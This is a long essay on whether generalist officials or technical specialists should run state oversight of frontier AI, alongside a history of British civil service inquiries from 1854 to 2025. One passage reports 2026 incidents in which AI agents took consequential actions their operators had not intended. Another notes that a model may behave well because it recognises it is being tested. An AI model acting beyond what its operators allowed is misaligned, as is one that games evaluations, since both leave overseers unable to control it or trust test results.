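# Generalist administrators or technical specialists in state oversight of frontier AI

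## The two kinds of official and the work of overseeing frontier AI

British government employs two kinds of senior official. It employs generalists for their knowledge of how to run government and advise ministers. They move between subjects such as prisons, farm subsidies and AI, and need no training in any of them. It employs specialists, such as engineers, chemists and machine-learning researchers, for their professional or scientific knowledge of a subject. Politicians and officials have argued since the 1850s about which kind should hold the top posts, most famously over the Fulton report of 1968. The argument now extends to the state bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

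The two kinds overlap in practice, partly because specialists can learn to manage. Patrick Vallance trained as a doctor, ran drug research at GlaxoSmithKline, and became the UK government's chief scientific adviser and then a minister. In July 2026 the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named him chair of a new AI Taskforce, which directs AI strategy across departments. The chair reports directly to the Prime Minister, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, so the post requires at least as much skill with ministers as with science.

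Running government is also a skill. It requires knowing how a bill gets through Parliament, what the Treasury will pay for, which other department will object, and how to put a hard choice to a minister in two pages. People get good at this over years, and a generalist who spends a decade on energy policy learns a lot about energy. Specialists are expert only in their own fields, and a machine-learning researcher is a layperson in virology.

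### How a British department works

The minister at the head of a British department is a politician who sits in Parliament and answers there for what the department does. The permanent secretary, a career civil servant who stays when the government changes, runs the department and answers to MPs for how it spends its money. Policy officials, most of them generalists, write the advice, typically a short paper with options and a recommendation. Professional advisers such as lawyers, economists and scientists supply facts for the paper or comment on it, and the minister chooses. By convention the advice stays private and the minister takes the blame. Much of the old quarrel between generalists and specialists is about who writes that paper, and whether a scientist who disagrees with it can reach the minister without going through its author.

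### Three AI bodies and their legal powers

An evaluation body is a state organisation that tests AI models and reports the results, whether or not it has legal power over developers. A regulator has legal power to set requirements, demand information or impose penalties. Of the three bodies that matter most for frontier AI, only the European one is both an evaluation body and a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023, when the UK government made an earlier taskforce permanent (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In July 2026 the government broke up the science department, which had housed AISI, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and co-ordinates the other departments (*Machinery of Government changes*). AISI "is not a regulator" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026), and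 it sees models before release because developers agree to show them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It works through voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US innovation policy. The news outlet Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that, in mid-2026, no statute defined CAISI's role and nobody in the federal government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to it.

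The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Other authorities enforce other parts of the Act, but the Office handles general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

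The British and American positions may change. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government without committing to any. In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told MPs that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. Yet at the end of November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), still offered companies AISI's evaluation without obliging them to accept it. In June the House Science Committee (2026) took up a bill that would establish the American centre in statute, inside the same standards agency.

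### The jobs inside oversight

Overseeing frontier AI involves six jobs: choosing what to test, running the tests, judging the developer's own evidence, drafting rules, deciding whether to act, and answering to parliament and the courts. Each job requires different knowledge and raises different disagreements.

Choosing what to test takes knowledge of how models behave and of the harm in question. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, takes a biologist as well as a machine-learning researcher. But expertise doesn't settle the choice. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons, notes that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Politics also affects the choice. When the government changed AISI's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, the science secretary, Peter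 Kyle (2025), said the new name better fitted its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Choosing that focus partly means ranking harms, which a chemist has no special authority to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the British framework. Until someone supplies those definitions, testers partly set them by choosing what to measure.

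Few people dispute that specialists should run the tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Its builders have to write software around the model, get it to perform at its full ability, and notice when a score reflects a bug. They also have to keep rebuilding their tests as models improve. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber task the best models could finish reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Narayan (2026) presented this result to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*.

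It is less clear which specialists a testing team needs. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its own case, and that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. AISI stopped the activity, investigated, published the results, and began tightening its test environments with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Narayan is the minister responsible for AISI, so this account deserves some caution. Still, it suggests that skill in testing models does not guarantee skill in containing them, and that containment may depend as much on security engineering and routine operational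 work as on machine learning.

Officials need to be able to judge the developer's own evidence because the developer has its own test results and knows how it trained the model. This requires the state to be what British officials call an intelligent customer, an organisation that knows enough to specify, question and judge technical work that others do. A good lawyer or auditor can spot a missing step in a safety argument, but it probably takes someone who has run tests on models to suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Many of the people who know enough have worked for the developers or may do so next, and this "revolving door" raises doubts about their independence. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role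 at Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA doesn't test models for the state, but a testing body that recruits from the same small pool will face the same question. Expertise also doesn't help officials judge evidence that the firm withholds. The MP Liam Byrne complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of what an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

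Drafting rules needs lawyers, people who know the existing regulators, and people who know what the wording would mean inside a company. For a duty to report serious incidents, one person has to know what an incident looks like in an agent's logs, and another has to know whether a court could enforce the definition. Narayan described British ministers considering changes to the country's cyber-security framework while AISI contributes evidence and technical expertise, which leaves the drafting to others. People disagree about whether specialists should draft the rules themselves, and about whether to write rules for models at all. Lloyd argued that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, which would give the drafting to people who know medicines or banking better than they know AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of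 AI* (2026), found that many regulators now deal with some AI harms and that no single body co-ordinates them.

Then somebody has to decide whether to block a release, insist on a fix, or leave the developer alone. They have to understand the test results and weigh consequences that the tests don't measure, such as lost growth or a quarrel with an ally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Few people would let a laboratory make the largest of those decisions. It is harder to settle how much weight the decision-maker should give the technical findings, and which smaller decisions, such as demanding a second test, a specialist body could make alone. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before the US government restricted them in 2026, but Transformer judged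 that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

To answer to parliament and the courts, an oversight body needs a good record of who knew what, and people who can explain technical judgements to those who could not have made them. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He read out passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the two had signed as AISI's directors. The government published the letter the same day, although it usually keeps advice private. MPs could therefore compare the advice with what the Prime Minister made of it, but they were questioning him, not the directors. Some would prefer specialists to defend their findings in person, while others fear that this turns officials into political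 actors. Courts matter more where the oversight body has powers. AISI takes few decisions that a judge could overturn, whereas a company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### A test of competent oversight

Judging which mix of officials does these jobs well requires a standard that doesn't refer to their training. Oversight counts as competent when the responsible body notices the hazard, can check the firm's claims independently, gets action taken, and can be held accountable.

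How well an oversight body notices problems has to be judged by what it could have known at the time. Warning signs look obvious after an accident, and an inquiry that works backwards from the accident will find them.

Independent checking means that the body has its own tests, data or experts, and that its access does not depend on the firm's goodwill. AISI meets the first requirement but not the second. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that any action will follow when its assessment differs from the company's.

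The body can get action taken without holding the power itself, by persuading someone who does. A law on its own is not enough either. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first.

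Accountability means parliament, the courts or the public can find out what the body did and make it change course. A technically excellent body can still be unaccountable if it keeps its findings secret or does not record why it let something pass.

A body can also do well on one part of the test and badly on another. In mid-2026, Transformer described CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but little influence over outcomes. The EU AI Office could have the opposite problem, with enforcement powers but too few staff to use them. Before the Office's powers took effect, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the group Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work.

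The test deliberately leaves out the absence of accidents, because major accidents are rare enough that a lucky overseer and a good one can look alike for years. It also leaves out the downsides of oversight, which is a weakness because a body that blocked every useful model could pass all four parts.

### Who tests, who leads, who decides

People who say that experts should be in charge of AI oversight may mean that specialists should do the technical work, that a specialist should lead the organisation, or that specialists should make the final decision. The right answer can differ for each role. In Britain, AISI's researchers run the tests, its directors lead it, and ministers, who are neither generalist officials nor specialists, decide. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the Commission still makes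 the legal decision.

Evidence on one of the three questions is often weak evidence on the others. Even if only machine-learning researchers could build a sound evaluation, it would not follow that one of them should run the institute. Similarly, a good democratic argument for leaving the decision to ministers does not establish whether their adviser should be a historian or an engineer.

Leadership is the hardest of the three to assign to a generalist or a specialist based on the work, because the work calls for both kinds of skill. The head of an evaluation body has to recruit researchers whom AI companies also want, and to know when those researchers are wrong. The head also has to defend a budget, keep developers co-operating without getting too close to them, and report unwelcome findings to a minister early enough for the minister to act.

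## What official inquiries into the British civil service found, 1854 to 2025

Since 1854, British governments have repeatedly appointed people to examine who should staff the civil service. From 1918 onwards, the inquirers kept reaching much the same conclusion, that senior officials knew too little about the subjects they handled. Governments accepted parts of their advice but kept appointing generalists.

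### Northcote, Trevelyan and Macaulay, 1854

In the early 1850s, people often got government posts through family or political connections. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked Sir Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the Treasury, how to improve the service. Trevelyan and Sir Stafford Northcote, a politician and former official, wrote a report in response, which appeared in February 1854.

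Trevelyan later recalled, in a passage quoted by the historian Heather Ellis, that the European revolutions of 1848 "gave us a shake" and led to five years of investigations into public offices. In March 1854 The Spectator described the published volume as some 368 pages long, with reports on the Treasury, the Colonial Office, the Board of Trade and others. The scheme for the whole service took up about twenty-two pages. The Spectator explained later that month that ministers had asked people who knew the service well to describe its state and propose changes. Northcote and Trevelyan had worked through individual departments before they proposed to reorganise the whole service.

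Northcote and Trevelyan concluded that the service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They thought that sick pay and pensions appealed to the sickly, and that lazy people could succeed by avoiding flagrant misdeeds (Willis, 2019). They wanted competitive examinations, promotion on merit and easier movement between departments. The novelist Anthony Trollope, who worked for the Post Office, rejected the insult in *The Civil Service as a Profession*, though he admitted that men did not join out of ambition and that others usually chose the career for them to secure an early income.

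In the same year a committee under the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay reported on recruitment to the Indian service. Macaulay, who was Trevelyan's brother-in-law according to PoliticsHome (2024), also wanted examinations. But the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968) pointed out that the two reports differed over what candidates should have studied. Macaulay praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing connected with their future work, because he believed success in hard study showed general ability. Northcote and Trevelyan saw possible advantages in newer and more relevant subjects, such as geography and political economy. As the two services grew, people forgot the difference, and the tradition of the "all-rounder" owed more to Macaulay.

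The evidence from 1854 supports the generalist tradition less than the tradition's later prestige suggests. Northcote and Trevelyan had good grounds for saying patronage produced bad appointments, but their case did not depend on whether an able classicist made a better official than an able political economist or engineer. The idea that specialists should rank below administrators also came partly from India, where engineers and railwaymen were subordinate to the men who governed.

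The government set up the Civil Service Commission in 1855, but competitive examination did not become the main way in until about fifteen years after the 1854 report, according to the Civil Service blog's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015). In August 1860 The Spectator reported that 1,179 people had competed for 259 appointments in the past year. It also counted 2,479 failures, all but 106 of them for ignorance of elementary matters such as spelling or arithmetic. These figures are good evidence that the examinations kept out people who lacked basic skills, but they don't show how well the successful candidates later governed.

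### Haldane, 1918

Towards the end of the First World War, the government asked a committee under Lord Haldane, a former Lord Chancellor, to examine how departments divided their work. Ministers had hurriedly created several departments during the war, and these lacked a clear purpose in peacetime. The committee wanted more research before decisions, closer links with universities, outside advisory bodies, and officials who specialised in their own department's work. In *New development*, a history of attempts to move beyond generalism, Collins (2025) calls this the first official recognition that civil servants needed to specialise.

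Haldane meant specialising in a subject, so an official in an agriculture department would learn about farming, whereas a modern "policy professional" learns how to make policy in any department. Collins thinks this is perhaps the Haldane recommendation with the least influence today, and reports that one contemporary complained of the committee's "mental mistiness". The argument seems to have rested on how departments ought to fit together, so it is better read as a principle of organisation than as a finding about which officials did better work.

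### How the Fulton Committee worked

Harold Wilson, who became Prime Minister in 1964, had been a temporary official during the Second World War. He had apparently complained then about the power of the Administrative Class, the small group of generalists at the top, over specialists like himself. Critics including the economist Thomas Balogh had been pressing Labour to make the service more expert, and the Fabian Society's *The Administrators* (1964) made the same case. In 1965 a Commons committee criticised civil service recruitment. In February 1966 Wilson appointed a committee of twelve, chaired by his wartime colleague Lord Fulton, to examine the service's structure, recruitment, management and training.

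Wilson chose the committee's members, who included two permanent secretaries and a senior government scientist. But in *The 1964-70 Labour Governments and Whitehall Reform*, a study based on government files, Theakston (2004) calls it effectively a "Labour" committee whose reformist conclusions were almost predictable. Two of its most influential members, the academic Norman Hunt and the economist Robert Neild, belonged to a circle of Labour supporters, advisers and friends of Wilson.

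Wilson also limited the inquiry's subject by telling Parliament that officials would remain the confidential advisers of ministers, who alone answered for policy, and by excluding the number and functions of departments. Fulton's committee could therefore say who should advise ministers and manage departments, but had little room to consider who should decide. Its members complained that the ban on discussing the machinery of government had limited them at many points. Sir William Armstrong, who became Head of the Civil Service in 1968, later said that the inquiry had "put the cart before the horse", because the state should work out how to organise its functions before choosing people to perform them. The inquiry also left out diplomats, the Post Office and industrial workers, but still covered 459,000 staff.

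The members took written and oral evidence, commissioned surveys, and visited France, Sweden and the United States. They also set up a Management Consultancy Group, led by Hunt, to look more closely at daily work. The group included management consultants, a business executive and a Treasury official who worked on office methods. It studied selected areas of the service, described what people did there, and looked for poor organisation and wasted ability. It found, for example, that young Executive Officers, the middle rank below the Administrative Class, were doing routine work well below their qualifications.

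The group's report filled a separate volume. Lord Shackleton, the minister responsible for carrying out the reforms, told the House of Lords in July 1968 that in some ways it mattered more than the main report, according to Hansard. He also admitted that some of its reasons for particular recommendations might have been "post hoc rather than pre hoc". Hunt, who ran the fieldwork, also helped to draft the committee's conclusions, so the group's observations were not an outside check on the argument, though they are valuable as descriptions of real jobs.

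### The charge of amateurism

Fulton's committee opened by claiming that the civil service still rested on the philosophy of the amateur. It said the service still saw the ideal administrator as a "gifted layman" who could take a practical view of any problem because he knew how government worked. Key people rarely stayed in one job for more than two or three years, and often moved to a very different field. As a result, the committee argued, administrators gave advice on subjects they did not understand well enough, could not judge whether existing policies made sense, and struggled to talk usefully to experts.

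The committee granted that frequent moves made people good at serving ministers and Parliament, but it did not think this was enough. An official might know how to take an energy bill through Parliament and still be unable to tell whether the engineers' estimates behind it were plausible.

Departments often put engineers and scientists in one hierarchy and reserved policy and money for a parallel hierarchy of administrators. In a road-building branch, for example, engineers might design the road while administrators controlled its budget. The committee said this arrangement slowed decisions, left nobody clearly in charge, and denied specialists responsibilities that their counterparts outside government routinely had. It partly blamed the specialists' own training, because many could practise only their specialism. Britain had not produced an equivalent of the French *polytechnicien*, an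 engineer whose education also prepares him to run things.

The staffing facts partly supported this complaint. The service employed only 309 accountants, 64 of them temporary, or roughly one for every 1,500 staff. Only six accountants' posts paid more than £3,650 a year. The Treasury and departments excluded accountants from responsibility for financial control, which people with the same training often held in industry. The Administrative Class held the dominant position, although it had only about 2,700 members in 1968, compared with some 132,000 professional, scientific and technical staff.

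The government employed 19 economists in 1963 and 106 in 1967, and created a separate Economist Class in 1965. The committee cited the 1963 figure as an example of how slowly the service recognised new skills. But the increase came before the committee reported, so ministers could evidently hire specialists without rebuilding the whole service.

The committee nevertheless wanted to rebuild the civil service. Each official belonged to a class, which determined the jobs they could do and their likely route to promotion. There were 47 general classes, whose members worked in most departments, and over 1,400 departmental ones. A scientist who would have made a good manager might never reach the promotion board for a management post that belonged to another class. The committee proposed to replace all the classes with a single set of grades and to fill each post according to what the job required.

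### Two kinds of professional

In its chapter on staffing, the Fulton Committee's *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service* described two kinds of professional whom government needed. Specialists, such as doctors and engineers, had skills that they could also use outside government, and the committee wanted them to get more management training and more responsibility. It wanted administrators to keep their skill in running government but add real knowledge of a field, by specialising early in either economic and financial work or social policy. Newspapers picked up the word "amateur", but the committee did not propose replacing administrators with scientists.

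The committee expected administrators and specialists to work together. It argued that an economist who took on daily administration would stop being a first-rate economist, because the work would leave too little time to keep up with economics. For the same reason, an administrator in a technical department should understand the engineers' language without trying to duplicate their knowledge. This part of the report offers little support for having experts do every job, but it implies that a generalist who supervises technical work needs years in the field.

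Members disagreed about how early the specialising should start. Eight wanted recruiters to favour graduates with relevant degrees, mainly in social studies, mathematics, science and engineering. Four opposed this "preference for relevance", for reasons close to Macaulay's. They feared it would shrink the pool of able candidates and penalise people for choices some had made at thirteen. They also pointed out that many private employers hired on general ability and trained people afterwards.

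The four had one piece of comparative evidence, which came from the Centre for Administrative Studies, where new administrators took courses in economics. By the end, the best of those who had not studied the subject at university compared very well with those who had. This suggests that an able recruit can learn a good deal of a subject after joining, though the evidence is limited to the best students and their performance on a course.

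### Lord Simey's dissent

Lord Simey, an academic, signed the report but wrote a reservation to its first chapter. He thought the chapter was unfair because it left out what the service had done during the war and in the return to peace, and made a modern institution sound like a Victorian relic. He argued that Lloyd George's national insurance scheme and two world wars had produced a more active Administrative Class, and that the position of specialists had improved greatly since 1945. In his view, the service had fallen behind only in the 1950s, so it needed to evolve further.

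Simey rejected the description of administrators as amateurs. He said members of the Administrative Class at the Treasury had an "immense amount of expert knowledge" and had been prominent in improving the long-term planning of public spending. He suspected his colleagues were giving too much credit to the qualifications people brought with them and too little to what they learned at work. Administrators also had to explain things to ministers and MPs who were not experts, a task with no real equivalent in industry.

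Simey also did not think that new techniques could replace judgement. Linear programming and cost-benefit analysis were useful, but someone still had to decide what public policy should value. He wrote that both kinds of official were necessary, and that the hard problem was how to divide responsibility between them. He warned that Canada's experience cast doubt on the idea that abolishing classes would by itself make a service run more smoothly, and that informed critics thought the government had hired economists faster than departments could use them well.

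Some of this evidence is weak. Simey reported that the people who rebuilt the French service after the war had admired the British Administrative Class, but that shows only that the class had a good reputation. The Treasury example is better evidence because it concerns actual work, but it can also support the majority's view. Officials who become experts in public spending by working on it for years have done much of what Fulton wanted every administrator to do.

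The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Simey was one of the four who opposed preference for relevance, and they accepted in a joint statement that every graduate administrator needed a thorough grounding in the subject of the job. He and the majority disagreed about whether the existing service already provided that grounding, or could with modest changes. If administrators moved every two or three years, it is hard to see how most of them could have acquired it.

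In the Lords debate, Lord Brooke, a former Conservative minister, sided with Simey. He agreed with most of the recommendations but said the report read like "a piece of advocacy rather than a balanced appreciation". He blamed governments for overworking senior officials and cited the Cabinet Office as an example of outstanding efficiency that rested entirely on the amateur tradition.

Another peer, Lord Gladwyn, recalled asking the general in charge of wartime anti-aircraft defence how he managed his scientists without knowing any science. The general answered, "They are like my hounds. I tell 'em by their cry." The story is a good defence of the generalist leader, although it depends on having scientists to lead.

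Baroness Sharp, a former permanent secretary of the housing ministry, gave more damaging testimony (Hansard, 1968). She disliked the word "amateur" and opposed "preference for relevance", but she agreed that the service had overdone the cult of the generalist, especially near the top. She said that new permanent secretaries far too often came from a quite different part of government with no real knowledge of the department's work, and that they were sometimes moved mainly to solve a personnel problem elsewhere. Sharp had succeeded under the old system and had no obvious reason to criticise it, so her testimony deserves more weight than the same complaint from one of its opponents.

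### What governments did with Fulton's proposals

Wilson wanted to accept the report quickly. Roy Jenkins, the Chancellor, and Denis Healey, the Defence Secretary, led the opposition in Cabinet, and Wilson needed a second meeting to win its agreement. In June 1968 he accepted three central proposals: a Civil Service Department to take over management of the service from the Treasury, a Civil Service College, and the abolition of classes.

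Wilson himself vetoed preference for relevance, though reformers later blamed obstructive officials for Fulton's failures. The file Theakston cites for the decision dates from May 1968, a month before the report came out, but in July Lord Shackleton was still telling the Lords that the government would have to face the question.

The abolition of classes was only partly carried out. Armstrong accepted that the system needed simplifying but considered a single structure for everyone unworkable. Between 1971 and 1972, under Edward Heath's government, the service merged the Administrative, Executive and Clerical classes, created new groups for scientists and technical staff, and opened its top three grades, some 700 to 800 posts, to officials of any background. Specialists below those grades gained less. According to Theakston, the two largest unions, which represented executive and clerical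 staff, worked with senior administrators to keep the barriers that protected their members' jobs.

Collins says that Fulton's unified grading has survived largely unchanged, but he overlooks how limited it was at the start. He argues more convincingly that common grades, which were intended to help specialists, also helped generalists by making it easier to move between different kinds of work. He adds that little remains of Fulton's plan to recruit people into one field and keep them there.

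The new institutions did not last either. The college opened in 1970 and closed in 2012. Margaret Thatcher abolished the Civil Service Department in 1981, thirteen years after Wilson created it. *The Official History of the British Civil Service* (2011) also dates "the Fulton years" from 1966 to 1981. Collins says the department lasted 23 years, which would put the abolition in 1991, after Thatcher had left office.

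Historians and participants disagree about who was responsible for the limited results. Norman Hunt, by then Lord Crowther-Hunt, and the journalist Peter Kellner argued that senior officials had smothered the reforms. Theakston finds some resistance in the files but gives more weight to ministers' loss of interest. He also faults the report itself, whose 158 recommendations did not form a coherent programme and often endorsed changes already under way. Theakston's explanation seems more convincing, since it was ministers who vetoed the preference for relevant degrees.

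### From career anchors to "the end of the generalist"

After Fulton, reviews of the civil service became more frequent and focused on costs and staff numbers. But in 1993 John Oughton of the Cabinet Office's Efficiency Unit examined how people reached senior posts. He challenged the preference for candidates who had held many different jobs, and proposed "career anchors", fields of work that would limit how widely an official moved. The government accepted the idea in 1994, did little about it for ten years, and revived it in 2004. Collins considers Oughton's proposal the first substantive recommendation for limiting generalism, though Fulton's two groups of administrators had much the same purpose.

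The service then tried to make policy work a profession. In 1999 a Cabinet Office team listed the skills policy officials should have, but left departments to decide what to do about them. A board to lead the new policy profession followed in 2009. Ministers promised better policy skills in their 2012 reform plan, but in practice this meant five days of self-chosen training a year. In 2019 the profession still had no core funding.

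Tamara Finkelstein, then head of that profession, reopened the argument in February 2025 at an event held by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Collins describes her as announcing "the end of the generalist", though the event's title phrased this as a question. Grama and Thomas, who work at the institute, give a fuller account in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*. Finkelstein valued people who could fix problems in a complicated political setting, but objected to generalists who belonged to no professional community and learned only on the job. She planned "policy anchors", communities of officials who work in one field, such as climate and environment.

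Grama and Thomas supported her. They wanted clearer standards and better training, but argued that these would not be enough unless officials also stayed longer in their posts and learned more about their subjects. Patrick Vallance, then science minister, said at the same event that one could be "a professional specialist in policy".

Treating policy work as a profession makes the generalist's existing skills easier to teach and assess, whereas policy anchors are meant to give officials knowledge of a subject. An official could meet every standard for working with Parliament and ministers and still be unable to follow a discussion of how a laboratory tests an AI model. Haldane and Fulton were mainly worried about this lack of subject knowledge, which only the anchors and longer postings address.

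Collins complained that Finkelstein had ignored the history. His main objection is that if officials win promotion by showing a wide range of experience, they will keep moving between jobs, whatever the profession's standards recommend. He quotes Jonathan Slater, a former permanent secretary at the education department, who said that "what matters is what is rewarded". Collins therefore doubts that the profession's central team can succeed unless ministers take a serious interest and the service changes how it decides pay and promotion. He relies on a reading of past reforms and did not test one, but his argument is a plausible explanation for why so little changed when so many people agreed with the diagnosis.

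### Testimony, headcounts and results

All these inquirers could describe the civil service better than they could measure its performance. They could establish that departments kept accountants out of financial control, or that promotion boards never saw certain candidates. Such facts are hard to dispute, and they matter because a state wastes much of what its specialists know if it keeps them away from decisions. The claim that different officials would have made better policy is harder to establish, and it rested mainly on the opinions of people who knew the system.

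Even the Fulton Committee's surveys had no comparison group. A Treasury study found that 46 percent of Executive Officers under forty, and 53 percent of Clerical Officers, thought their work did not fully use their abilities. The committee called this disturbing but acknowledged that it had no evidence on whether young people in similar jobs elsewhere felt the same.

The four complaints about generalists are not independent findings, because each inquiry drew on the same institution and often on the same earlier reports. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. Later reviewers were not much better at measuring what reform achieved. Collins notes that they often called a change successful because officials processed things faster, without asking whether the policy worked any better.

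In 1968 Lord Shackleton told the Lords that parts of the transport and technology ministries and of the Navy Department already gave professionals some control over finance and contracts as well as technical work. Comparing cost, delay and mistakes in those branches with the same measures in branches that kept administrators and professionals in separate hierarchies would have tested Fulton's complaint far better than collecting examples of duplication.

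## The arguments for generalists and for specialists

Without such comparisons, both sides argued mainly from experience and principle. Most of the classic texts are older than the Fulton report. Some are about who should advise a minister, and others are about who should make the final decision.

### The generalist's skill

Sir Edward Bridges, head of the civil service from 1945 to 1956, gave the best-known defence of the generalist in his 1950 lecture *Portrait of a Profession*. He argued that each department builds up a "departmental philosophy" from years of finding out what works, and that officials owe ministers the benefit of it, even when it conflicts with the minister's own ideas. In a passage Stanley quotes in *The Fulton Report*, an online history of the inquiry's background, Bridges described an official who was "less easily elated, less readily discouraged than most men" and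 who had learned that the results he wanted often came about in unexpected ways.

Half a century later, the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Richard Wilson, made a similar case in *Portrait of a Profession Revisited* (2002). He said that because permanent officials serve one government after another, each department has a "corporate memory" that even an inexperienced government can use. In *Tomorrow's Government* (2006), he said the older generation of officials' skills lay in writing, argument and advice.

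C. H. Sisson, a poet who had spent twenty years in the civil service, made a more constitutional argument in *The Spirit of British Administration* (1959). Parliament holds the minister responsible for everything the department does, which is fair only if the department does what the minister wants. He thought officials with strong professional convictions would come between the minister and the staff, so he valued an administrator with few ideas of his own. Neal Ascherson called this virtue "dumb pliancy" in his review of the book for The Spectator, *Blackest Whitehall* (1959).

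The specialism of Sisson's administrators was "the awareness of ministerial responsibility", a phrase J.H.E. quoted in *Servants of the Crown*, a review in a New Zealand newspaper. Sisson thought government was essentially a matter of keeping a political group united, so his administrators asked whether Parliament, other departments and the public would accept an action. Judging this is a real skill that a chemist's training doesn't supply. But acceptability is a poor guide to physical facts, since a Cabinet can agree unanimously that a machine is safe when it isn't.

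Ascherson contrasted Sisson with Brian Chapman, an academic whose book on European administration appeared at about the same time. Chapman argued that political control had been adequate in the nineteenth century but was no longer enough for a modern administration. If he was right, obedient officials don't make a department accountable, because neither the minister nor Parliament can follow most of what it does.

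In a 2012 speech, the politician Oliver Letwin revived the case for generalists (Institute for Government, 2012). He gave administrators four tasks: keeping track of settled procedures, turning ministers' decisions into action, giving advice, and making sure that government acts lawfully and properly. He was referring to only about 20,000 people, or 5 percent of the civil service. In *So farewell, Sir Humphrey*, Tony Travers suggested that generalists can also stop several parts of government from working against one another, because they can understand enough about each.

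Bridges's and Letwin's arguments both depend on experience, so they are hard to use in defence of a service that moved people every two years. A retired official commenting on the institute's article agreed "wholeheartedly" with Letwin, but said that mainly people with some years of experience would have the qualities he described.

### Laski's case against experts in command

Harold Laski, a socialist political scientist at the London School of Economics, attacked the rule of experts in *The Limitations of the Expert* (1931). He thought the training that makes someone an expert also damages their judgement outside the field. According to the extracts in Administrative Law Matters' *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, the expert "sacrifices the insight of common sense to intensity of experience". The expert discounts evidence that doesn't match his own, dislikes ideas expressed in unfamiliar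 terms, and belongs to a profession that doubts whether outsiders can know anything. He also "rarely understands the plain man", who has to live with the results.

Laski argued mainly that a government has to combine different kinds of knowledge, whereas an expert stays expert by not trying to fit his subject together with everything else people know. He wanted experts to explain what a policy would do and how dangerous it was, and to leave the final choice to others. Lord Simey's later dissent from Fulton rested partly on the same distinction.

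The argumentation scholar Charles Arthur Willard observed that specialists, like politicians, must rely on other people's authority when a claim crosses from one field into another. An engineer in charge of a broad organisation would soon be relying on experts in other fields.

Laski exaggerated, as Administrative Law Matters concedes, and he was describing a type of person rather than reporting a study. Some of his complaints apply equally to career administrators, who can also become set in their routines and distrust outsiders. His argument also concerned people in supreme command, so it gives elected politicians a reason to overrule scientists without giving generalist officials any special right to do so.

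### Balogh and Weber on untrained masters

The economist Thomas Balogh criticised Bridges's tradition in *The Apotheosis of the Dilettante* (1959). He noted that ministers are usually amateurs in their department's subject, and that the permanent secretary is supposed to make up for this. But under the British system, a new minister and a new permanent secretary might arrive at the same time, neither having studied the department's problems. Balogh called this "two tier dilettantism" and thought such departments could only drift with events.

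Balogh blamed the way the civil service chose people. After years of teaching candidates, he thought that the entrance examination favoured "the grasshopper mind and the exhibitionist". The Victorians had designed the service for a state that did little, whereas a planned economy needed administrators who understood production, trade and finance. Few governments now want a planned economy, but his argument also applies to any government that sets rules for a complicated industry, because it needs to know how the industry works.

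Harold Dodds wrote in *The Role of the Expert in Government* that the jack-of-all-trades suited a simple economy but had become an anachronism in the United States. In Britain, the specialists' union Prospect answered Letwin by saying that work such as buying computer systems needed "intelligent customers, not administrative generalists". The union has an interest in saying so, but a department that cannot judge a supplier's proposal is still in a weak position.

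The German sociologist Max Weber had described the underlying problem decades earlier in *Economy and Society* (published posthumously in 1922), where he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. Officials have technical training and know the files, the precedents and what the department has already tried. They can increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret.

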